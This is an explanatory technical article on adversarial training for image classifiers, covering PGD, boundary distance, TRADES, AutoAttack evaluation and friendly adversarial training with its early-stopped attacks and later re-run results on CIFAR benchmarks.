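# Weighting adversarial training examples by distance to the decision boundary, and stopping training attacks early

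## Adversarial training and distance to the decision boundary

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, most often an image classifier, to withstand inputs deliberately altered to cause errors. The standard method alters every training image as harmfully as a fixed limit allows, then fits the model to the altered images. Since 2018, a number of researchers have varied this treatment from image to image. Some stop altering an image soon after it fools the model, some give each image its own limit, and some give more weight in the training loss to images close to being misclassified. All of these methods depend on how close an image lies to the classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which its top two classes tie.

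### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration can be tiny. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, change its answer by shifting an image's pixel values by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

Most work on weighting examples and stopping attacks early uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The standard perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is 8/255, so an attack may change every colour value by up to 8 levels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, explain that researchers choose such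 thresholds so that the true label should stay the same anywhere within the budget. A robust model's prediction should therefore stay the same too.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, strictly defined, is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so in practice the term means accuracy under some named attack.

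### The min-max objective and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave standard adversarial training its usual formulation, which for n training images reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, and xᵢ is the i-th training image, with correct label yᵢ. The perturbation δᵢ comes from the set 𝒮 of allowed changes, which on CIFAR-10 means all changes of at most ε per colour value. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The inner maximisation searches for the allowed version of each image with the highest loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those versions.

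No formula solves the inner problem for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ indicates, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each value moves up or down by the step size α, or stays the same where the gradient is zero. The projection Π then brings any value that is more than ε from the original image back within that limit. PGD-K repeats this K times. Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of 2 levels each, starting from a random point inside the budget. Seven steps can cover 14 levels, more than the budget of 8, so an image can reach the edge of its allowed region and then keep moving along it.

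Madry et al. had reasons to trust PGD despite its simplicity. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They had also tried training on a weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step. The resulting networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against PGD at large perturbation budgets.

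### Measuring the distance

For a linear classifier the distance to the boundary has an exact formula. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input value and b is a constant, and let the sign of the score decide the class. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε does the most damage by moving every value the full ε, each in the direction that its weight makes harmful. The score then shifts by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Setting that shift equal to the size of the score gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary:

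$$d(x) = \frac{|f(x)|}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, derive this along with the versions for other ways of measuring a perturbation.

A linear classifier with weights 3, −2 and 1 and constant −0.88 gives the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) a score of 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.88 = 0.12. The absolute weights sum to 6, so the distance to the decision boundary is 0.12 / 6 = 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255. Moving each value by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score gives (0.48, 0.42, 0.28), which scores zero. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is enough to change the class. If the first value were 0.6, the score would be 0.42 and the distance 0.07, about 18 levels, and no attack within the budget could succeed.

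With three inputs, the sum of absolute weights is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the sum grows with the number of values, so changes too faint to notice in individual values can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this effect on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range.

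*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines an input's margin as its distance to the decision boundary. A correctly classified image is robust at budget ε exactly when its margin exceeds ε.

The formula does not hold exactly for deep networks because their effective weights vary with the input. Near any given input, though, a linear function can approximate the network. The input's distance to the boundary with a rival class is then roughly the gap between the two logits (the model's raw class scores) divided by the sum of the absolute entries in the difference of their gradients. DeepFool computes this distance, moves to the estimated boundary, and repeats the calculation from there until the class changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say this greedy procedure may miss the smallest perturbation. The estimated distance also depends heavily on the method. On one CIFAR-10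 network, DeepFool needed an average change of 2.3% of the image's length as a vector, while the fast gradient sign method needed 12%.

Finding the true minimum distance to the decision boundary is a non-convex, NP-hard problem, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reports that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimate this distance. The paper's own attack, FAB, repeatedly steps back towards the original image to find a nearer crossing. A successful attack can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it, because the boundary is no farther than the perturbation it found, and a closer crossing may exist in a direction that it never tried.

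Searching carefully for the decision boundary around every image in every epoch (one pass through the training set) would take too much computation, so the methods that use distance rely on faster proxies, such as the number of PGD steps needed to fool the model or the gap between logits. The logit gap depends on the scale of the logits as well as on distance. Multiplying all logits by ten makes the gap ten times larger but does not move the boundary. Dividing the gap by the norm of its gradient with respect to the input corrects for this, because the gradient also grows tenfold.

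### What robustness costs, and TRADES

Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Part of the reason is that a simple boundary may separate the images themselves but still cut through the small boxes of allowed perturbations around them. A boundary that avoids all the boxes has to be more complicated. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some predicted the same class for every image.

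*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into natural error and boundary error, which add up to it exactly. Natural error comes from inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error comes from inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Boundary error therefore depends on margins, which suggests a training loss that treats the two errors separately.

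They also built an example in which the two parts conflict. The inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no natural errors, but an attack can push any input over the nearest edge, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. The example proves that a conflict is possible, but it is less informative about photographs, because its true class changes within the attack budget. For photographs, the choice of 8/255 should prevent this.

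Their method, TRADES, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images. In the multi-class form, as given in *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities on the perturbed image differ from those on the clean one. The usual weight β for CIFAR-10 is 6, and ten PGD steps approximate the maximum. The correct label y appears only in the first term. The penalty asks for the same prediction before and after the perturbation, whether or not that prediction is right, and so pushes the boundary away from the data.

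### Testing a model that claims to be robust

A test attack may fail to find an adversarial example for an image because none exists or because the search was too weak, and the score is the same in both cases. Accuracy measured under an attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only lower that bound.

The most common test is PGD-20, which runs the training attack for more steps. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had 50.0% accuracy under PGD-7, the attack used to train it, and 45.8% under PGD-20. Testers can also strengthen PGD with restarts, running it from several random points and counting the model as wrong on an image if any run succeeds. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their model's accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 steps, 90.4% under 20 such runs, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps.

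More steps and restarts do not help PGD if the loss does not provide a useful gradient. When a model gives the correct class a probability very close to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks towards zero and computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing its logits by a constant, which does not change the model's decisions. PGD had been ineffective against the model but was far more successful after the division. This is gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients are not useful to the attack, even though adversarial examples exist.

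The CW attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses logits instead of probabilities. It maximises the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Extreme rescaling of the logits can in principle still make the attack fail, so Croce and Hein divide this difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which cancels the scale. They call the result the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss.

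Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning:

- PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with a step size that starts at twice the budget and halves whenever progress stalls;
- the same search on the DLR loss, aimed in turn at each of nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the nearest point on the boundary;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and allows itself 5,000 queries per image.

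An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models without random components and found lower accuracy than the original papers claimed in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13. For three well-known CIFAR-10 models the figures, in per cent, were these (the budget is 8/255 for the first two and 0.031 for TRADES):

| Model | Clean | Claimed robust | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
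|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Ding and colleagues (MMA) | 84.36 | 47.18 | 50.12 | 41.74 | 42.47 | 55.53 | 41.44 |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 84.92 | 56.43 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |

MMA, which gives every example its own perturbation budget, is slightly ahead of standard adversarial training on the claimed figures but 2.6 points behind under AutoAttack. The gap between the two PGD columns is a warning sign, at more than eight points for MMA and only half a point for the standard model. A method whose advantage shows up only under cross-entropy PGD has probably made adversarial examples harder for that attack to find without removing many of them.

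Robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is still an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test but also lists any lower accuracy found with another attack. It excludes models with random components or zero gradients, because a standard set of attacks does not evaluate them reliably.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Longer training usually helps ordinary image classifiers, or at least does not hurt them, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that it can make adversarially trained ones less robust. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. They called this robust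 overfitting. It lowered robust accuracy by 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 22.8 points on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Researchers have since disagreed about whether easy or hard training examples cause it.

Of the remedies Rice and colleagues tested, keeping an earlier saved model worked best. This early stopping of training is separate from stopping an attack early. With the same architecture and PGD-20 test, the best checkpoint of plain PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy, compared with the 56.6% that TRADES had reported as a substantial advance. TRADES had itself relied on an early checkpoint, and its accuracy fell to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to convergence. The two methods were also close under AutoAttack, a stronger test, with 53.42% for an early-stopped model from Rice and colleagues and 53.08% for TRADES in Croce and Hein's evaluation.

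Comparisons therefore have to use either the best checkpoint of each method or the last checkpoint of each. A new method's best checkpoint will beat a baseline's last one by several points even if the method has no effect. Clean and robust accuracy also have to come from the same checkpoint. In the CIFAR-10 run, clean accuracy was 86.1% at the best checkpoint and 86.6% at the last, and no single model had both 86.6% clean and 56.8% robust accuracy.

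Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score also leaks information from the test set. Rice and colleagues instead chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images. For a smaller network, that checkpoint scored 53.1% on the test set, only 0.2 points below the 53.3% of the checkpoint chosen by test score.

### Three separate choices

Departures from uniform treatment fit into one expression, which averages over n training examples:

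$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,L\big(\theta,\tilde{x}_i,y_i\big),\qquad \|\tilde{x}_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon_i$$

The condition on the right limits each value of the perturbed image x̃ᵢ to within εᵢ of the original. Standard adversarial training sets every budget εᵢ to 8/255 and every weight ωᵢ to one, and uses K steps of PGD to increase the loss on x̃ᵢ as far as those steps allow.

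- **How far to push the perturbation.** Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, keep the common budget but halt PGD soon after the model misclassifies the image, so that x̃ᵢ ends up just across the boundary.
- **How large a budget each example gets.** MMA sets εᵢ to an estimate of the example's own margin. An image far from the boundary then faces a larger perturbation than 8/255, and an image close to it a smaller one.
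- **How much the example's loss counts.** Here the attack and the budget can stay as they were, and ωᵢ rises for examples near or across the boundary, measured for instance by how few PGD steps it takes to fool the model.

Weighting examples and stopping attacks early are separate choices in the formula, but both change how much each example influences the parameters. Cross-entropy gives a larger gradient when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct class, so stopping an attack just past the boundary reduces the example's influence even when its weight is one.

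## Friendly adversarial training: stopping the attack early

Standard adversarial training runs PGD for its full number of steps on every image, even if the model already misclassifies the image after two. Zhang and colleagues argued that the extra steps do harm. Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), stops the attack on each image when the model first misclassifies it, or a few steps later, and trains on the resulting image. If the model still classifies an image correctly after every step, FAT treats it the same way as standard adversarial training does. They reported higher clean accuracy without a loss of robustness. Later re-runs have confirmed the gain in clean accuracy, but FAT is slightly less robust than standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and clearly less robust on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

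### The cross-over mixture problem

PGD keeps increasing the loss even after the model misclassifies the image. Once a perturbed image crosses the decision boundary, any remaining steps push it deeper into the region of the wrong class. Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane and a ten-step attack. From the sixth step on, the perturbed points of one class lay among the unperturbed points of the other. A model that has to fit both must give neighbouring points different labels, which takes a very contorted boundary. They called this the cross-over mixture problem and used it to explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and why some runs fail to learn anything.

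The classes are unlikely to overlap in the photographs themselves, because a change of 8 levels per colour value does not turn a bird into a deer. Zhang and colleagues looked for the overlap in the network's intermediate layers. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on the birds and deer of CIFAR-10, starting with clean images, and then attacked it with PGD-20. When they projected the seventh layer's outputs onto two dimensions, clean birds and clean deer formed separate clusters. The two classes were heavily mixed after the full attack but stayed mostly apart when the attack stopped at the first error. A 41-layer network gave the same result for deer, horses and trucks.

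The small network had first been trained on clean images, and an attack can fool such a network by a wide margin. The mixing in the seventh layer also depends on the network's current parameters, which training on the mixed examples is supposed to change. The plots make it plausible that the full attack is too hard to learn from early in training, but they give little evidence about the end of training. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with larger budgets are better evidence for the problem.

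### The objective

FAT leaves the outer minimisation of adversarial training alone and changes the inner search. For image xᵢ with label yᵢ, the friendly adversarial example is

$$\tilde{x}_i=\arg\min_{\|\tilde{x}-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\tilde{x},y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,\tilde{x},y_i)-\min_{y}L(\theta,\tilde{x},y)\ \ge\ \rho$$

The second term in the constraint is the loss the model would have if the label were its most probable class. When that class is the correct one, the difference between the two terms is zero, so any positive ρ (rho) forces a misclassification. FAT uses the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that satisfy the constraint, whereas standard adversarial training uses the one with the highest loss, without this constraint.

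With cross-entropy, the difference in the constraint equals the logarithm of the ratio between the highest probability and the correct class's probability. Because the probabilities come from a softmax, this logarithm is the gap between the two logits. The constraint therefore requires the largest wrong logit to exceed the correct one by at least ρ.

With only two classes, a lead of g gives a loss of ln(1 + eᵍ), so the lowest permitted loss occurs when the lead is exactly ρ. For ρ = 0.1 that loss is 0.74, compared with 3.05 if a full attack pushed the lead to 3. The gradient of the loss on the correct logit has size 1 − p, where p is the correct class's probability. This is 0.52 for the friendly example and 0.95 for the fully attacked one, so an image that the attack fools easily has a little over half the influence on the parameter update that it would have under a full attack.

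When no perturbation within the budget fools the model, FAT uses the highest-loss perturbation, as standard adversarial training does.

### PGD-K-τ, line by line

Finding the exact friendly example would be as hard as finding the exact worst case. Zhang and colleagues approximate it with early-stopped PGD, which they write PGD-K-τ. K is the maximum number of steps and τ (tau) is the number of extra steps to take after the first misclassification. The algorithm runs as follows for one image:

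1. Start from the clean image, with no random perturbation.
2. If K has reached zero, return the current image. Otherwise compute the model's prediction for it.
3. If the prediction is wrong and τ is zero, stop and return the current image.
4. If the prediction is wrong and τ is above zero, lower τ by one.
5. Take one ordinary PGD step of size α, project back into the budget, lower K by one, and return to line 2.

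The small linear classifier used earlier to illustrate distance can also illustrate the procedure, starting from the input that scored 0.12. A positive score means the correct class. Suppose K is 10 and τ is 1. The step size is 0.007 and the budget is 16/255, or about 0.063, as in some of Zhang and colleagues' runs. The absolute values of the weights sum to 6, so each step lowers the score by 6 × 0.007 = 0.042.

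| Steps taken | Score | Prediction | τ | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | correct | 1 | take step 1 |
| 1 | 0.078 | correct | 1 | take step 2 |
| 2 | 0.036 | correct | 1 | take step 3 |
| 3 | −0.006 | wrong | falls to 0 | take step 4 |
| 4 | −0.048 | wrong | 0 | stop |

The attack ends after four steps instead of ten. PGD-10 would have reached the edge of the budget at the ninth step and finished at a score of −0.256. The friendly example is less than a fifth as far past the boundary as the PGD-10 example would have been.

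Setting τ = K recovers standard adversarial training, because the attack then always runs all K steps. With τ = 0, if the model misclassifies the clean image, the algorithm stops before the first step and trains on the clean image itself. A good part of each batch is therefore unperturbed early in training, when the model still misclassifies many clean images. For such an image, the exact objective would instead use the misclassified version with the lowest loss, which can mean perturbing the image back towards the decision boundary to help the model. The algorithm never does this because PGD only moves in directions that increase the loss.

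Zhang and colleagues treat τ × α as an approximation to ρ. The approximation is rough because τ × α is a distance in pixel values and ρ is a difference in loss. One more step raises the loss more for an image with a steep gradient than for one with a shallow gradient, so a fixed τ corresponds to a different ρ for each image.

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner independently developed adversarial training with early stopping (ATES), also in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as support for their formulation. Later methods such as GAIR-FAT and ARoW-FAT combine early stopping with losses that weight the examples.

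### A bound on the adversarial risk

Zhang and colleagues justified FAT with an upper bound on the adversarial risk, which is the probability that some perturbation within the budget fools the model on a randomly drawn input. A slightly simplified version of the proof uses cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms. Let x̃ be the friendly example if one exists and the highest-loss perturbation otherwise.

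Suppose first that some perturbation fools the model on an image. The image then contributes 1 to the risk. The model misclassifies x̃, so some wrong class has at least as much probability as the correct class. The two probabilities add up to at most one, which leaves the correct class with at most 1/2, and the loss −log₂ p is at least 1. Now suppose that no perturbation fools the model. The image contributes 0, and the loss cannot be negative. The loss is at least as large as the contribution in both cases, and averaging over inputs gives

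$$\Pr\big[\text{some } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } X \text{ fools the model}\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_Y(\tilde{X})\big]$$

Deep learning software uses natural logarithms, under which a misclassified input can have a loss as low as ln 2, or 0.69. The right side of the inequality must then be multiplied by 1.44. A constant factor does not change which parameters minimise the bound.

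The published theorem has two more terms on the right-hand side, ρ and the loss on the clean image. The clean loss appears because Zhang and colleagues split the error into natural and boundary error, as TRADES does, and bound each part separately. Neither term is needed. The expression above already counts any image that the model gets wrong without perturbation, since the unperturbed image lies within the budget. This is convenient for FAT, which trains on perturbed images alone and never computes a clean loss.

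Standard adversarial training satisfies the same inequality, with the highest-loss perturbation in place of x̃. Its loss is larger, so its bound is looser, and Zhang and colleagues present FAT's tighter bound as the theoretical case for the method. However, minimising a tighter bound does not necessarily produce a better model. The tightest possible bound is the risk itself, which gradient descent cannot train on because it is 0 or 1 for each image and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The result of training depends on which parameters minimise the loss and whether gradient descent reaches them, and the inequality doesn't determine either. It would also hold for a method that trained on images chosen at random from the wrong side of the boundary, as long as it picked one whenever one existed.

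The proof also assumes a perfect search, and PGD only approximates one. Suppose PGD ends at a perturbation where the correct class has probability 0.8, but another perturbation within the budget would fool the model. The loss is 0.32 and the image contributes 1 to the risk, so the bound fails for that image. Standard adversarial training has the same weakness. Evidence that early stopping helps therefore has to come from experiments.

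### Choosing τ

Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every value of τ from 0 to 10. They kept K at 10 and the budget at 8/255, and ran each setting five times. Clean accuracy fell as τ grew, and kept falling past τ = 2. Robust accuracy, which they measured with PGD of up to 100 steps and with the CW attack, rose over the first few values and then levelled off. They concluded that τ between 0 and 3 is enough, and that larger values lower clean accuracy without improving robustness.

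Changing τ trades clean accuracy against robustness, and the trade-off is favourable at small values above zero. The model has its highest clean accuracy and lowest robustness at τ = 0, and the first extra step or two restore most of the robustness that full PGD training gives. Zhang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which came out in the same year, so it is unclear whether the plateau would look as flat under that attack.

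### Savings in computation and the automatic curriculum

Every PGD step needs a backward pass to compute the gradient. Standard adversarial training with K = 10 uses ten backward passes per image for the attack and one more for the parameter update. In the worked example above, FAT would use four for the attack. Zhang and colleagues counted the average number of backward passes per image over 100 epochs on three networks, for both FAT and its TRADES version. Early stopping reduced the number substantially in each case, and a smaller τ reduced it further.

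Stopping early saves fewer steps as training goes on. A more robust model takes more steps to fool, so the step count rises, with a small jump at epochs 60 and 90, when the learning rate drops. To turn the lower count into shorter training time, an implementation has to drop finished images from the batch. Otherwise the graphics processor, which attacks all images in a batch together, keeps computing until the most resistant image is done.

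Zhang and colleagues interpret the rising count as a curriculum, meaning that training moves from easy material to hard. Two earlier methods also used curricula for adversarial training, but they needed someone to decide when to raise the difficulty. Curriculum adversarial training (Cai, Liu and Song, 2018) increases the number of PGD steps over the epochs. Dynamic adversarial training (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure of how far the attack has converged. In FAT, the difficulty depends on the model's own predictions, because the attack runs longer on images that the model keeps classifying correctly.

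Zhang and colleagues set part of the curriculum by hand. For their main results, they started τ at 0 and raised it by one at epochs 50 and 90, on a schedule chosen in advance.

### Training at larger budgets

If cross-over mixture breaks adversarial training, the problem should get worse as the training budget grows, and early stopping should delay the breakdown. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.03 to 0.15, keeping the main test budget at 8/255 (about 0.031). The robust accuracy of standard adversarial training rose slightly, then dropped sharply once the training budget passed about 0.06. FAT with τ = 0 or τ = 1 kept working at larger budgets, while FAT with τ = 3 began to fail beyond 0.09. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, standard adversarial training broke down past 0.03.

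The failure at τ = 3 is the most informative of these results. More steps past the boundary should cause more mixing, and τ = 3, which allows the most extra steps, was the first of the three settings to fail, though later than standard training. The gap in clean accuracy between FAT and standard training also widened as the budget increased.

Accuracy under the CW attack fell for both methods once the training budget exceeded about 0.075, even though accuracy under PGD kept rising. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to PGD and CW following the gradients of different losses and so producing different adversarial examples. A model that trains on many PGD examples gets better at resisting PGD in particular. The gap between PGD and CW accuracy resembles the one between MMA's two PGD scores, and it is a warning sign for the same reason.

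In the worked example, the input had moved by 0.028 per value after four steps. That is within a budget of 8/255, so doubling the budget to 16/255 would not change the training example. A larger budget only affects images that the model still classifies correctly at the edge of the smaller one. On those images, the attack now goes further. FAT at a large budget therefore perturbs robust images more than fragile ones, much as max-margin training does by design.

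### The results on wide networks

The main test used WRN-32-10, a wide residual network of the kind Mądry and colleagues had used. Zhang and colleagues trained for 120 epochs, ran each setting five times and reported the model from the last epoch. They took the figures for the three comparison methods from the 2019 paper on dynamic adversarial training and used its test procedure. The figures in the table are percentages on CIFAR-10, and all attacks have a budget of 0.031.

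| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.30 | 56.10 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| Dynamic adversarial training | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |
| FAT, training budget 8/255 | 89.34 | 65.52 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| FAT, training budget 16/255 | 87.00 | 65.94 | 49.86 | 48.65 |

The row at 8/255 shows the effect of early stopping alone, because its training budget is effectively the same as the baseline's. Clean accuracy is 2.04 points higher. PGD-20 accuracy is 0.33 points higher, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.41 between runs, and CW accuracy is within 0.02 points of the baseline's. FAT's only large robustness gain is 9.4 points under FGSM, the single-step attack and the weakest of the three.

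With FAT at 16/255, clean accuracy is 0.30 points below the baseline and PGD-20 accuracy is 4.06 points above it. Compared with FAT at the smaller budget, clean accuracy is 2.34 points lower and PGD-20 accuracy is 3.73 points higher. Nearly all the gain in robustness therefore comes with the larger budget, which also cancels the clean accuracy that early stopping had added. The table has no result for standard training at 16/255 on the same network, so it can't show how much of the 4.06-point gain is due to early stopping and how much to the larger budget. On ResNet-18, standard training began to collapse at about that budget, so early stopping probably made the larger budget usable.

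Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model can be robust without compromising its accuracy on clean images. That is true compared with other adversarially trained models, but Mądry and colleagues' network, when trained ordinarily, had a clean accuracy about six percentage points above the best FAT result.

The baseline was also old, since its 87.30 and 45.80 match the figures that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced the weighting method GAIRAT, reports a newer baseline. Five of the paper's six authors had also worked on FAT, and it uses the training settings from FAT's published code. In its experiments, standard training on WRN-32-10 ended at 86.62% clean accuracy and 46.73% under the same PGD-20 test. FAT at 16/255 beats those figures by 0.4 points clean and 3.1 points under PGD-20, so it keeps most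 of its advantage over the newer baseline, as long as the test is PGD and the comparison uses the last checkpoint.

### Early stopping inside TRADES and MART

The same stopping rule works with other training losses. FAT for TRADES runs the TRADES search, which does not use the correct label, but stops it τ steps after the prediction first differs from that label. The search has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero.

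On the wider WRN-34-10, with β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean accuracy, 56.61% under PGD-20 and 54.47% under CW. FAT for TRADES with a training budget of 8/255 reached 86.60%, 55.98% and 54.29%, gaining 1.7 points in clean accuracy but losing about 0.6 points under PGD-20 and 0.2 under CW. With a budget of 16/255, it reached 84.39% clean accuracy and 57.12% under PGD-20. The PGD-20 result was half a point above TRADES, but the CW result, 54.36%, was slightly below it.

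Zhang and colleagues found the same thing with MART, a relative of TRADES that puts more of its penalty on images the model gets wrong. At 16/255, early stopping raised MART's PGD-20 accuracy from 58.24% to 59.13% and its clean accuracy by 0.8 points, but lowered its CW accuracy from 53.67% to 52.85%. With a training budget of 8/255, a bigger network, WRN-58-10, improved the TRADES version to 87.09% clean accuracy and 55.43% under CW, though this gain reflects network size more than early stopping.

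### Re-runs with best checkpoints and restarts

Zhang and colleagues compared models from the last epoch, when robust overfitting has already lowered the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training by several points. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* also compared the best checkpoints, using WRN-32-10 and five runs per method. Its version of FAT raised τ from 0 to 6 over training, compared with 0 to 2 in the original. It also added a stronger test attack, PGD+, which runs 40 steps from each of five random starting points.

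| Checkpoint | Method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Standard | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| Best | FAT | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 |
| Last | Standard | 86.62 | 46.73 | 46.08 |
| Last | FAT | 88.18 | 46.79 | 45.80 |

At the best checkpoint, FAT gained 2.24 points in clean accuracy over standard training, but lost 0.72 under PGD-20 and 5.14 under PGD+. The PGD-20 loss alone would be a good exchange for the gain in clean accuracy. But between PGD-20 and PGD+, accuracy dropped by 5.1 points for FAT and only 0.7 for standard training, so PGD-20 was missing many adversarial examples that FAT had left in place. Checkpoint selection may have made this worse. The best checkpoint was the one with the highest PGD-20 accuracy on the test set, and this rule can favour a point in training when the model happens to resist that particular attack.

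Under PGD-20, FAT appears to overfit almost as badly as standard training, with accuracy falling from 51.24% to 46.79% between checkpoints. Under PGD+, accuracy only falls from 46.14% to 45.80%, so FAT's PGD-20 peak was largely an artefact of the weaker test. The same paper reports that FAT with a smaller τ avoids robust overfitting on ResNet-18, and attributes this to robustness improving more slowly over the epochs. A model with a lower peak has less robustness to lose later in training.

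### Re-runs under AutoAttack

Two later papers report AutoAttack results for both FAT and standard training, all with an attack budget of 8/255. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses FAT as a baseline for its own weighting method and averages five runs. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses FAT as a baseline for a method that trains separate networks on clean and adversarial images and merges their parameters.

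| Source | Data and network | Clean, standard | Clean, FAT | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.86 | 87.97 | 44.90 | 43.90 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.80 | 89.70 | 48.46 | 47.48 |
| Wang, Mo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32 | 87.72 | 44.37 | 43.14 |
| Wang, Mo and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32 | 89.65 | 46.11 | 44.73 |
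| Wang, Mo and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10 | 61.71 | 23.87 | 20.01 |
| Wang, Mo and colleagues | CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 57.74 | 65.30 | 25.64 | 21.38 |

FAT has higher clean accuracy and lower AutoAttack accuracy in every row. On CIFAR-10 it gains 1.9 to 3.4 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.0 to 1.4 points of AutoAttack accuracy. In the first paper the standard deviation between runs is 0.3 to 0.5 points on WRN-32-10 and larger on ResNet-18, so a single one-point loss would be weak evidence of a real difference. Four losses of about this size, from two groups and on two networks, are less likely to be due to chance.

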